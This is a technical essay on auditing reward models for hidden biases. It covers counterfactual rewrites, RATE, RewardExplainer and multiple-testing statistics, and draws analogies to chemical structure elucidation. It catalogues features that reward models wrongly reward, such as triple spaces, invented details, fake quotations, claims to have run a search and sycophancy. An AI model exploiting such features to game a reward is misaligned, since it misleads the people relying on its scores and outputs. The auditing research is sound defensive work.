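No rewriter can reliably change one attribute of a text and nothing else, and the unintended changes can also affect the score. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes ideal counterfactuals for text as intractable and uses a language model's rewrites as approximations.

Some edits change the content as well as the attribute being tested. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, the original response asks what the user means by "task rabbit". GPT-4o, told to make the sentiment positive and change nothing else, replaced the question with an explanation of the service. The score went up, but the new version also answers the user. In an example from *RewardExplainer*, the prompt asks why cattle can fly. The edit, meant to put a direct answer first, adds "No—cattle cannot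 fly" to a muddled response that mentions cattle having wings. The score rises from 0.30 to 3.03, but part of the increase may come from clearing up the muddle.

Changes in length are another problem, especially when the original response is very short. Some of the conspiracy-theory answers were bare refusals such as "I can't help with that," and suggesting a mental health professional makes them several times longer. Part of the average gain of 2.5 to 3.2 points could therefore come from adding any text to a short refusal, rather than from the suggestion itself. An auditor could check this by adding a neutral sentence of the same length to the same refusals.

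The instruction to add an attribute sometimes conflicts with the rewriter's other instructions. One attribute in Wang and colleagues' final test was long, multi-sentence bullet points in lists of TikTok ideas, but the standard instructions told the rewriter to keep the length about the same. R(A) was +6.37 with GPT-5-mini as the rewriter, +0.27 with Claude Haiku and +0.99 with Grok. Only 77% of the edited responses had the attribute, compared with more than 90% for each of the other 16 attributes. The rewriters probably resolved the conflict in different ways, so the three R(A) values may not measure the same thing.

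There are several ways to reduce these errors:

- **Ask for minimal edits.** Wang and colleagues tell the rewriter to preserve length, style and tone, and not to fix mistakes. *RewardExplainer* first has a language model find the phrases that express the attribute, then centers the edit on them. On a 10-point scale for edit quality, this raised the average for removing an attribute from 8.0 to 9.3. For adding one, it rose only from 9.4 to 9.6.
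- **Use rewriters from different companies.** With triple spaces, the three rewriters gave +1.27, +1.20 and +1.00, so one rewriter's quirks can't explain the effect.
- **Check what else changed.** *VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of language-model judges, sets limits on word overlap and length for its edited pairs. Wang and colleagues had one language model guess the attribute from a pair, and a second compare the guess with the real one. The two nearly always matched.

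These precautions can't rule out a side effect that all the rewriters share, such as a tendency to tidy up the text. The quality checks might miss it too. GPT-5-mini gave a 9 or 10 to over 95% of the edits by Claude Haiku and by itself, but a reward model can react to differences that a language model rates as trivial, like extra spaces.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues deal with shared side effects by comparing two rewritten versions instead of a rewrite and an original. In their method, called RATE, a language model first rewrites a response to remove the attribute, then rewrites the result to put it back. (If the original lacks the attribute, the order is reversed.) The estimated effect is

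R(A) = average of (score of the rewrite with A − score of the rewrite without A)

To see why this helps, suppose the score is the sum of two parts. The attribute contributes a, and everything the rewriter might change by accident contributes s₀ in the original and s₁ after a rewrite. Comparing the original with one rewrite gives a + s₀ − s₁, which is wrong unless the accidental changes have no effect. Comparing the two rewrites gives a + s₁ − s₁, which equals a.

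Reber and colleagues tested this on movie reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the vowel, the typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6. If we compare the original with the first rewrite, the initial vowel seems to lower the score by 2.0 points. RATE compares the two rewrites instead, which gives the correct effect of zero. As they added more typos, the single-rewrite estimates got worse, while the RATE estimates stayed near zero.

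The correction is exact on average if two assumptions hold. The accidental changes must not depend on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the attribute, and their effect on the score must not depend on whether the attribute is present. Length could easily violate the first assumption, because a language model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop some when it shortens one. Rewriting twice doesn't cancel this difference in content. An auditor can test for such problems the way Reber and colleagues did, by varying how strongly the attribute correlates with something else in the sample and checking whether the estimate changes.

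On real reward models, RATE gave much smaller effects for length than a simple comparison of average scores. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. They also found that a reward model designed to reduce an earlier model's length bias had improved less than the simple comparison indicated. Rewriting 25,000 movie reviews twice for RATE cost about $60 in 2024.

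The correction is relevant to Wang and colleagues' results. Their method calls for rewriting both versions, but to save money they use the original response as the version without the attribute. If all three rewriters tidy the text slightly, any reward for the tidying is counted toward every attribute. But for one attribute, R(A) was probably too small, because about a third of the original responses already had the attribute and those pairs compared two versions with it. Having the rewriter take the attribute back out would help with both problems.

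### Training a model to explain the scores

*RewardExplainer* uses counterfactual tests to train a language model to write better explanations of why one response outscored another. Training has four steps:

1. *Imitate.* GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs of responses, and a smaller model learns to write similar ones.
2. *Propose.* The smaller model writes several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs.
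3. *Test.* A rewriter adds the attribute to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first score rises and the second falls.
4. *Learn.* Further training makes the model more likely to write explanations like those that passed, and less likely to write ones like those that failed.

Once trained, the model can explain a new pair without rewriting. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed both tests on 300 new pairs, with Qwen3-4B as the smaller model. The first column shows, for comparison, the results when GPT-4o chose from the fixed list of attributes that Jiang and colleagues used.

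| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o | After step 1 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

Training on the test results helped with all three reward models, but more than half of the explanations still failed, and some of those that passed may be wrong. An irrelevant edit that moved each score up or down at random would pass both tests 25% of the time. The actual rate could be higher, because the lower-scoring response is more likely to have faults that an edit fixes by accident, and the higher-scoring one is more likely to have strengths that an edit damages. Making irrelevant edits of the same size to the same pairs would show what pass rate to expect by chance.

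The researchers searched for biases in RM-Mistral-7B using 50 pairs. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human label for that pair. Human labels therefore have the same role as the judge in Wang and colleagues' method. GPT-5.5 combined the remaining explanations into six possible biases. *RewardExplainer* illustrates each one with a change to the same answer, "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

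| Possible bias | Change to the answer |
|---|---|
| Padding | repeats the prediction in a second sentence |
| Polished, prestigious style | "may anticipate" replaces "can expect" |
| Repeating the user's context | mentions the earlier accuracy of 68% |
| Broadening the scope | brings up precision and recall |
| Decisive wording | "should expect" replaces "can expect" |
| Uncertainty in numbers | adds a confidence of 80–90% |

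These six candidates rest on few examples. If the reward model disagreed with the human labels on 30% of the pairs, all six came from 15 pairs, and some of those labels may be wrong. Two of the candidates, decisive wording and stated uncertainty, also conflict. Both could be real on different prompts, but an auditor would need to measure R(A) for each on a larger, clearly described set.

The researchers then tried to remove the biases found in each reward model. They had GPT-4o add one of the biases to the rejected response in human-labeled pairs, and a second GPT-4o call checked that the preferred response was still better. They trained the reward model on 528 to 811 of these pairs, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. As a control, they trained another copy on the same total number of ordinary pairs. Each cell below gives the scores before training, after the control, and after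 the targeted training.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench (general ability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

Targeted training beat the control on both bias benchmarks for all three models, though barely for Skywork. But on RewardHackBench, the control achieved at least 60% of the improvement. Several of RM-Mistral's six biases concern style, yet in the benchmark's style category the targeted version scored slightly below the control for RM-Mistral and FsfairX, and matched it for Skywork. The gains over the control came mostly from other categories, such as sycophancy and off-topic answers. The training was useful, but it is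 only weak evidence that the explanations were right. A better control would add attributes that had failed the counterfactual tests.

### Testing with only a dataset

An auditor who has preference data but no reward model can rewrite the responses, but has no scores to compare. The auditor can instead collect new labels by making counterfactual pairs from responses in the dataset and asking people which version they prefer. It takes about 385 labels per attribute to estimate how often people prefer one version over the other to within five percentage points.

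This assumes that the new annotators have the same preferences as the original ones and follow similar instructions. It also assumes that people judge near-identical pairs the way they judge ordinary ones. If two answers differ only in a closing compliment, a new annotator will notice it, whereas the original annotators may have been comparing the facts. A language model can label the pairs more cheaply, but then the auditor has to show that its labels are consistent with the preferences in the dataset.

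The auditor can also train a reward model on the dataset and test that model instead. This adds the assumption that the stand-in learned its preferences from the labels, though some may come from the language model it started as. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open-weight reward models and argue that they inherit representations that shape their behavior. The auditor can train stand-ins from several language models and keep only the effects that appear in all of them. Training another stand-in on randomly reassigned labels would help show which effects appear without any information from the dataset.

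Even then, a stand-in can't recover information that the labels don't contain. If longer responses in the dataset are always more informative, the stand-in may reward length, informativeness or both. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee describe reward models that treat verbosity as quality in this way, and train on counterfactual pairs designed to separate the two. Those pairs also need labels, so to find out which attribute the original annotators cared about, the auditor would have to ask people to choose between a longer answer and a more informative one.

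## Why the top-ranked candidate can be wrong

Scoring and testing give the auditor a ranked list of candidate explanations, but the top candidate may be wrong. It may rank first because the forward model made a mistake, because the right candidate was never on the list, or because its wording was easy to test. These problems have different remedies, and several can occur in the same audit.

### When prediction errors are larger than the gap

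ACD/Structure Elucidator predicts each candidate's carbon NMR spectrum and puts the structure with the smallest average deviation from the measured spectrum first. The predictions contain errors, so a wrong structure can come out closer to the measurement than the right one. Suppose the right candidate would fit better by a gap g if predictions were perfect, and the forward model adds an independent error with standard deviation s to each candidate's score. The chance that a particular wrong candidate beats the right one is

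P(wrong order) = Φ(−g / (s√2))

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If g equals s, the order is wrong 24% of the time. Halving s reduces that to 8%. Errors that affect both candidates equally cancel out, so a judge that scores every rubric too high by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, but one that favors long rubrics distorts it.

Elyashberg and Williams describe a test on 60 natural products, most of them published in 2000 and so absent from the program's reference data. A fast predictor, which takes a second or two per structure, ranked the right structure first about 80% of the time. A slower, more accurate predictor ranked it first in 58 cases and second in the other two. Three quarters of the lists had ten or fewer structures, so there were often few alternatives to rule out.

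The program ranks every candidate with the fast predictor, then rescores only the top 10 to 50 with the accurate one. This works because the right structure is usually near the top of the fast ranking even when it isn't first.

An auditor can likewise screen candidates with a cheap judge and rescore the best ones with a better judge. Suppose there are 250 candidates to test on 200 pairs each, and the better judge costs 20 times as much per verdict. Using the better judge for everything costs as much as a million cheap verdicts. Screening with the cheap judge and rescoring the best 20 candidates costs as much as 130,000. Wang and colleagues similarly save money by dropping some of the attributes with the lowest change in reward before they use the more expensive judge.

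Screening fails when the weaker judge can't detect the feature a candidate describes. For example, if it can't detect extra spaces, a candidate about spacing will never reach the better judge. To check for this, the auditor can give the better judge a random sample of the rejected candidates and see whether any belonged on the shortlist.

If the top two candidates change places when the auditor switches judges, the gap between them is probably within the forward model's error. A different kind of evidence may then show which is right. One of the program's first real cases was a breakdown product of an alkaloid that had been in a sealed tube for about ten years. The program ranked the right structure second. An experiment that detects which hydrogen atoms are close together in space gave four correlations of a certain kind, whereas every other leading structure would have given only three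 or fitted the spectra badly. The program also ranked the right structure second for an alkaloid whose structure chemists had failed to work out in 1991 and 1992. One such correlation and the masses of two fragments ruled out the other leading structures.

For reward models, counterfactual tests can provide the second kind of evidence. In *RewardExplainer*'s tests on the reward model FsfairX, explanations from the fixed list were 74.5% accurate at predicting preferences and GPT-4o's were 74.6% accurate, but GPT-4o's passed both counterfactual tests far more often.

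### When the right candidate isn't on the list

Some candidate always comes first, even if the search never generated the right explanation. It may be missing because a false constraint excluded it or because the generator only samples from the possibilities.

*MSNovelist* (Stravs, Dührkop and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the top-ranked candidate is wrong when a neural network proposes molecular structures. The system first converts a mass spectrum into a "fingerprint", a list of 3,609 estimated probabilities that the molecule has particular structural features. The network then generates structures that might have this fingerprint. The system keeps the 128 outputs to which the network assigns the highest probability, discards invalid ones, merges duplicates, and ranks the rest by how well they match the fingerprint. The researchers tested it on 3,863 spectra of known molecules, none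 of which the network had seen in training.

| Outcome | Share of spectra |
|---|---|
| Right structure ranked first | 25% |
| Right structure on the list but lower down (ranking error) | 20% |
| Right structure not on the list (coverage failure) | 55% |

The top candidate was wrong for 75% of the spectra, and in nearly three quarters of those cases the correct structure was not in the candidate list at all. Ranking the candidates by fingerprint put the correct structure first for 25% of the spectra, compared with 19% when Stravs and colleagues left them in the network's own order. Even perfect ranking of these lists could not exceed 45%, so going further would require a better generator.

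A coverage failure may not be visible in the scores. MSNovelist's top candidates had a median score of −5,886, compared with −5,883 for the best matches from the PubChem database (closer to zero is better). So the top candidates fitted the fingerprints about as well as anything in the database, although most were wrong. The wrong ones also tended to resemble the right answer. Of ten chosen at random, seven were close isomers of the true molecule, one had a partly wrong skeleton, and two were completely wrong. An audit could go wrong in the same way by reporting a preference for bullet points when the reward model rewards numbered steps.

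Stravs and colleagues also ran a version in which the network was given the molecular formula but not the fingerprint. It still generated the right structure for 31% of the spectra, and the ranking step put that structure first for 17%. They call this performance "deceptively high" because it came from generating many plausible molecules and sorting them afterwards. An auditor can run the same control by having the generator produce candidates without any scores or labels. If that list is nearly as good as the one produced with them, the generator's output mostly reflects general assumptions about reward models, and the search will probably miss a preference that nobody would expect.

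With planted attributes, an auditor can count the two kinds of failure separately. Suppose the search ranks 9 of 20 planted attributes first, ranks 4 lower, and never proposes the other 7. More careful scoring could fix at most the 4 ranked lower, while finding the other 7 would take more varied prompts, responses or generators. If someone suggests a better explanation after a real audit, the auditor can score it on the original data. If it beats the old winner, the search had a coverage failure. Otherwise, the ranking would have put it too low even if the generator had proposed it.

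*De Novo Structure Prediction from Tandem Mass Spectra*, a 2026 review, recommends that chemists treat the output of such generators as a shortlist of hypotheses. They can then narrow the list using other evidence, such as how long the compound takes to pass through a separation column and whether the organism could plausibly make it.

### When the winner was lucky

Stravs and colleagues also applied MSNovelist to spectra from nine species of bryophytes, the group of plants that includes mosses. They examined the seven spectra where its best structure outscored the best database structure by the most. The new structure explained the spectrum better in four cases and equally well in one. In the other two, the very large lead in score was misleading. This often happens when picking extremes. A candidate can have the largest lead because it is right, because errors in its score happen to favor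 it, or both.

The size of the problem depends on how many candidates compete. Suppose an auditor tests m attributes, none of which has any effect on the reward, and the errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed. The largest estimate will on average be about

Φ⁻¹((m − 0.375) / (m + 0.25))

standard errors above zero, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The table compares this with the threshold from the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. At 5% and 256 tests, each attribute has to pass at 0.05/256, or about 0.0002 (one-sided).

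| Attributes tested, none with an effect | Expected largest estimate (standard errors) | Bonferroni threshold (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 1,024 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

An auditor who tested 256 useless attributes against the single-test threshold of 1.6 would expect about 13 of them to pass.

In reward points, the inflation can be as large as a real bias. Wang and colleagues' figures for triple spaces on political questions imply that the change in score varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. With 32 pairs per attribute, the standard error of the average change is about 0.43 points. The best of 256 attributes with no real effect would therefore appear to raise the reward by 1.2 points, which is about as much as triple spaces actually raise it on those questions.

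Real effects also look larger than they are when an auditor selects them for being large. If true effects are centered on zero with a standard deviation τ, and each estimate has a standard error σ, the best guess at a true effect is

estimate × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ = 0.5 and σ = 0.43, an estimate of 1.2 should shrink to about 0.7. The formula also shows why comparing raw estimates is unfair when some attributes have fewer test pairs than others. The attributes with the fewest pairs have the largest errors, so they tend to fill both ends of the ranking.

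#### Testing again on new data

The Bonferroni threshold controls false findings but makes real ones easy to miss. The threshold is 3.5 standard errors, and the standard error is 0.43 points, so an attribute's measured gain must be about 1.5 points to pass. An attribute with a true gain of 1.2 points would pass only 22% of the time.

Held-out validation is usually a better use of the same budget. The auditor ranks all the candidates on one set of prompts, then tests only the top few on new prompts. Luck in the first ranking doesn't carry over to the new prompts, and the correction only has to cover those few candidates. Suppose the auditor keeps the best ten of 256 and tests each on 240 new pairs. The threshold falls to about 0.4 points. An attribute with a true effect of 1.2 points has roughly an 85% chance of making the top ten, and if it does, it will almost certainly pass the second test.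 Spreading the same total number of pairs evenly over all 256 candidates would find it only about 35% of the time.

Wang and colleagues tested the attributes left after each search on held-out prompts, using rewriters from three companies. An attribute passed if it met both conditions for a bias at the 5% level, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of attributes tested at this step. The researchers then removed duplicates and kept only attributes that people would consider undesirable, which left 17 from seven topics. Because an attribute can pass validation partly by chance, they tested the 17 again on a fresh test set.

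| Significant on the fresh test set | Attributes |
|---|---|
| For both the reward model and the judge | 10 |
| For the reward model only | 3 |
| For the judge only | 2 |
| For neither | 2 |

The other seven findings may still be true, because the final test was stricter. It required significance at 1% rather than 5%, and evidence from at least two of the three rewriters. Wang and colleagues checked this by taking the second-smallest of the three p-values, doubling it, and multiplying by 17, the number of attributes. Ending with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 points with every rewriter, so the reward model clearly rewards it, but it failed the test because the judge showed no preference either way.

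Each of the four attributes that failed for the reward model had its largest effect with GPT-5-mini, the only rewriter used during the search.

| Attribute | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "Notes" section in code documentation | +0.77 | +0.56 | +0.26 |
| Claiming to have run a search | +2.68 | +0.19 | +0.67 |
| Vocabulary from cognitive psychology | +2.22 | +0.42 | +0.24 |
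| Long bullet points for TikTok ideas | +6.37 | +0.27 | +0.99 |

GPT-5-mini also gave the largest effect for eight of the other 13 attributes, for a total of 12 of 17. If all three rewriters were equally likely to give the largest effect, a rewriter named in advance would do so for 12 or more attributes only about 0.2% of the time. GPT-5-mini may make stronger edits. But the search would also favor attributes that GPT-5-mini happens to add in a way the reward model scores highly, and new prompts can't remove that advantage if GPT-5-mini still writes all the edits. The second test therefore needs a new rewriter as well as new prompts, and ideally a new judge.

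### When the description is too narrow or too broad

A finding can pass every test and still describe the wrong thing. An example is Wang and colleagues' finding that Skywork-V2-8B rewards quotations from named officials in answers about made-up events. In one case, a user asks whether a newspaper corrected an election poll. The original answer says that it can't provide this information, and the rewritten answer adds that the editor-in-chief, Jane Doe, said, "That's false." Such additions raised the reward by 1.1 to 1.3 points, but the judge preferred the version with the quotation 8% to 18% of the time.

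The researchers tested a broader attribute that they wrote by hand, invented detail of any kind, and told the rewriter not to change whether the answer refused or complied. Invented detail raised the reward by 2.52 points (margin of error 0.51), and the judge's win rate was 0.156. The increase was about twice the effect of the quotations, which suggests that the quotations were a special case of a preference for invented detail. Training the reward model to dislike uncited quotations might leave most of that preference in place.

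An auditor can't use the made-up events to tell whether quotations have an effect beyond that of invented details, because any official's statement about such an event has to be invented. To separate the two effects, the auditor could use questions about real events and write four versions of each answer: with or without a quotation, and with true or invented details.

Descriptions can also be too broad. In the search that led to triple spaces, typographical errors in general lowered the reward by 0.40 points, but extra spacing raised it by 0.91. The effect of a broad attribute is an average over the edits the rewriter makes when told to add it. For example, if 90% of the edits are misspellings that lower the reward by 0.55 points and 10% are spacing errors that raise it by 0.91, the average is −0.40, but a different mix of edits could make it positive.

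A description can also cover too many prompts. Triple spaces mostly raised the reward in conversations that called for plain text, but they lowered it for math problems, Python debugging and short science explanations.

The ranking score affects which error is more likely. Suppose that in each of 200 pairs, one response contains invented details, and in 40 of those pairs it also contains quotations. The response with the feature wins 80% of the time in both cases. If the auditor ranks descriptions by correct predictions minus incorrect ones, the broad description (invented details) scores about 120 and the narrow one (quotations) about 24. If the auditor ranks by accuracy, the two have the same accuracy on average, but the standard error is 6.3 percentage points for the narrow description and 2.8 for the broad one. The narrow description will therefore often score higher by luck, and when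 the auditor tests several narrow descriptions, it is even more likely that at least one of them will.

To check whether a leading candidate is too narrow or too broad, the auditor can have a language model write a broader version and several narrower ones, then measure them all on the same prompts. If the broader version has a larger effect, as with invented detail, it is probably closer to what the reward model responds to. If the effect appears in only one of the narrower versions, the original was too broad. *RewardExplainer* rates explanations on scope separately from its other measures of quality. Explanations from the fixed list, whose attributes are general, got the lowest scope ratings for all three reward models.

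### When a model misreads the attribute

A program can find triple spaces almost without error. Deciding whether an answer contains invented details takes knowledge and judgment, and a language model will sometimes get it wrong. Its mistakes put some texts with the attribute in the group without it, and the reverse, which makes the two groups' average rewards more similar. If the mistakes are otherwise unrelated to the reward,

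observed effect = true effect × [P(A | flagged) − P(A | not flagged)]

Here P(A | flagged) is the share of flagged texts that actually have attribute A. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the texts that have A and 20% of those that don't, and the true effect of A is to add 2.0 points.

| Texts that have the attribute | Of flagged texts, share that have it | Of unflagged texts, share that have it | Observed effect |
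|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 1.20 |
| 10% | 31% | 3% | 0.56 |

Bold text that adds only 0.8 points would rank above the rarer version of this attribute, because a program can detect bold text perfectly. The ranking systematically favors formatting and stock phrases, which are easy to detect, over accuracy, invented facts and subtle flattery, which are hard to detect. A list of findings that is mostly formatting may therefore reflect what the detector can find more than what the reward model rewards.

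Ravuru and Srivastava's comparison gives some idea of the usual size of the problem. Their best language model agreed with the code 93.9% of the time on simple patterns and 84.8% on combined or negated ones. If half the texts have each pattern and mistakes are equally common in both directions, the observed effects would be 88% and 70% of the true ones. A combined or negated pattern would then need a true effect about a quarter larger than a simple pattern's to rank equally with it.

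Counterfactual pairs have a similar problem when the rewriter doesn't add the attribute or the original already has it. The observed effect is roughly the true effect times the difference between the share of rewrites that have the attribute and the share of originals that do. In Wang and colleagues' final test, this would shrink the observed effect hardly at all for triple spaces and by about a third for telling conspiracy theory believers that their vigilance is responsible. It would shrink the effect by about half for long bullet points in TikTok ideas, since 77% of the rewrites and 30% of the originals had them.

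The auditor can measure the detector's error rates by having people label a few hundred texts by hand, then divide the observed effect by the expression in square brackets. This corrects the estimate but increases its standard error by the same factor, so a weak finding doesn't become more significant. If the observed effect is 28% of the true effect, detecting the attribute takes about 13 times as many texts as with a perfect detector. A better detector often costs less than the extra texts. The correction also fails when the detector's mistakes depend on something else the reward model rewards. For example, if the detector tends to label long answers as expert, some of the reward for length will be counted as reward for expertise.

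MSNovelist's results show how much a ranking can depend on reading the features correctly. For 1,507 of the spectra, the predicted fingerprint was good enough for a PubChem search to rank the right structure first. On these, MSNovelist generated the right structure 68% of the time and ranked it first 61% of the time. The overall totals imply that for the remaining spectra it generated the right structure about 30% of the time but ranked it first only about 2% of the time. Some of this difference arises because Stravs and colleagues chose the 1,507 spectra from those on which the fingerprint had already worked. Even so, a misleading fingerprint can lower the right structure's rank after the generator has found it.

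### One idea in many wordings

A ranking may list "adds a confident closing line," "ends on an assured note" and "finishes with a strong statement" as three candidates, even though they are one idea. Such duplicates leave less room for other ideas. If a search keeps 16 candidates and 12 are versions of one idea, it keeps at most five different ideas. The repetition can also look like independent support.

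Testing several wordings of the same idea also makes its highest score more likely to be an overestimate. The highest of ten estimates with independent errors is on average 1.5 standard errors too high. With a standard error of 0.43, the best of ten wordings of an idea that truly adds 0.5 points would score about 1.2. A different idea that adds 0.8 points but has only one wording would usually rank below it. The advantage is smaller if all the wordings are tested on the same pairs, because they then share much of their error.

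Chemistry programs produce duplicates as well. ACD/Structure Elucidator can generate the same structure several times with the measured signals assigned to different carbon atoms. It keeps the copy whose assignment best matches the predicted spectrum, which Elyashberg and Williams call the "best representative". For the alkaloid's breakdown product, removing duplicates cut 1,268 structures to 111. MSNovelist writes molecules as text, and the same molecule can be written in several valid ways, so the program merges these versions before ranking.

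Aurich and Schymanski describe generators, such as SURGE, that avoid building duplicates at all. These generators use the NAUTY algorithm to give each structure a canonical label, which is the same however its atoms are numbered. They can check these labels while a molecule is still incomplete, and so avoid finishing the same structure twice.

English has no standard wording for an attribute, so several candidates can describe the same one. Wang and colleagues use a language model to group similar attributes, then check the final list by hand. *RewardExplainer* samples its explainer several times per pair of responses and removes explanations with the same meaning before testing any of them. This reduces the amount of rewriting. It also avoids scores inflated by chance, because the wording that is kept can't be chosen for its test results. An auditor who keeps the best-scoring wording should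 measure its effect again on new data.

Merging descriptions by meaning could combine typographical errors with triple spaces, which had opposite effects. It is safer to merge two descriptions only if they apply to nearly the same responses. Even that may not justify merging descriptions that clearly mean different things, such as "longer" and "more detailed". If these two attributes always occur together in the available responses, the auditor has no grounds for merging them or for ranking one above the other.

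## When several candidates fit equally well

In 1978, Gray and colleagues on the DENDRAL project tested how well their programs could distinguish fucosterol, a compound found in brown algae, from 39 of its isomers. A general theory of how molecules break apart eliminated six of the 40 structures but could not separate the other 34, which included fucosterol. When they added more knowledge about bonds, fucosterol tied for first place with seven other structures, so a random choice among those eight would have been right one time in eight.

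The team also tested five macrolides, which are antibiotics built around a large ring of atoms. Rules specific to macrolides shrank the sets of tied structures, in one case from 28 to 1 and in another from 27 to 5.

### Coarse theories and missing information

These ties shrank without any new measurements. The spectra already contained the information, and the general theory was too coarse to use it.

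Better knowledge doesn't help choose between candidates when the data lack the information to distinguish them. Two molecules can have the same atoms connected in the same way and differ only in shape, such as whether one group of atoms sits above or below the plane of the rest. Lindsay and colleagues explain that mass spectrometry is largely insensitive to such differences, so the early versions of DENDRAL treated these molecules as equivalent. A different kind of measurement is needed to tell them apart.

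A tie can come from the judge or from the data, and the auditor needs to know which. Suppose "gives practical advice" and "gives specific advice" reproduce a reward model's preferences equally well. The judge may be treating the two phrases as synonyms, in which case a better judge or sharper definitions could separate them using the pairs the auditor already has. But if every response in the data has both attributes or neither, no judge can separate them. To find out, the auditor can have people label a few hundred responses for both attributes. If a fair number have one attribute without the other, the judge is probably the cause.

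### Equal scores from different predictions

Two candidates can also get the same score by being right about different pairs. Clifford and colleagues had two language models, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, each write a list of principles for the same preference dataset, PRISM. Each model then used its own list to pick winners in held-out pairs. DeepSeek matched 65.7% of the labels and GPT-4o-mini 66.0%. The lists had little in common. DeepSeek's included expressing understanding of the user's concern and fully embodying a character's traits, while GPT-4o-mini's included inviting further elaboration and giving practical advice on cash flow.

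Clifford and colleagues chose these two runs because the scores were so close, so the example doesn't tell us how common such ties are.

If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, they would pick different winners in about 45% of the pairs, or 180 out of 400. When two lists are equally accurate, each is right on half of the pairs where they disagree. A tie with 180 disagreements is therefore evidence that neither list is the whole explanation. The auditor can investigate the tie without collecting new data by looking at what distinguishes the pairs that each list gets right.

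The statistician Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) describes it as many different models performing well on the same task. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within some margin of the best. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) extends the idea to explanations written by language models. An explanation belongs to its set only if it leads to nearly optimal predictions and is close to the true explanation. An auditor doesn't know the true explanation and can check only the predictions, so the auditor's set may include wrong explanations that predict well.

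The margin should depend on how often the candidates disagree. If two candidates pick different winners in d out of n pairs and have similar accuracy, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about

√d / n

Suppose two candidate explanations are tested on 400 preference pairs, and one is 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the other. If their predictions differ on 180 pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 3.4 points, so the lead means little. If their predictions differ on only 20 pairs, the standard error is about 1.1 points, and the same lead is more than two standard errors.

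### Ties that no preference data can break

Some explanations would remain tied even if the auditor had unlimited preference data. Take a reward model r and add an amount c(x) to each score, where c(x) depends on the prompt x but not on the response:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, which is

r′(x, y1) − r′(x, y2) = r(x, y1) + c(x) − r(x, y2) − c(x) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)

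The added amount cancels, so r and r′ give every possible choice the same probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". One reward model might score every answer about cooking 10 points higher than another does, and the labels could not show which was right. They also could not show whether people like answers about cooking more than answers about tax, because no annotator chose between the two.

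The same problem can affect whole groups of prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning preference strength, notes that scores are comparable only between items linked by similar comparisons in the training data. If annotators compare poems only with poems and computer programs only with programs, a reward model trained on their choices will still give a poem and a program scores that look comparable, but the data don't determine which should be higher.

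The scores an auditor gets from a reward model include whatever c(x) the model has, which can produce false findings. Suppose answers to coding questions score 3 points higher on average than other answers, and nearly all the code blocks are in those answers. If the auditor pools all the prompts, code blocks will appear to raise the score by almost 3 points even if they have no effect. Comparing responses to the same prompt avoids this, because c(x) cancels.

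For training a chat model, c(x) is usually harmless because it doesn't change which response to a given prompt scores highest. It matters if a developer keeps only the responses that score above 2.0, because that favors prompts with a high c(x). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that ambiguity about the reward is not a problem if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use.

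They also prove how much of a reward function unlimited data of different kinds can determine. In their setting, an agent takes a series of actions and receives a reward at each step. If people compare complete sequences and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the data determine each sequence's total reward, apart from one constant added to all of them, but not how that total is divided among the steps. If people also compare fragments of sequences, the data can determine the reward for every possible step. Preference data for chat models determine less, because each prompt can have its own constant.

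In this theory, annotators who sometimes make mistakes provide more information than annotators who never do. If two pairs of responses have score gaps of 0.1 and 5, an annotator who always chose the higher-scoring response would label both pairs the same way. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators choose the higher-scoring response 52.5% of the time in the first pair and 99.3% in the second, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the mistakes and on having many labels for each pair, but many preference datasets have only one label per pair.

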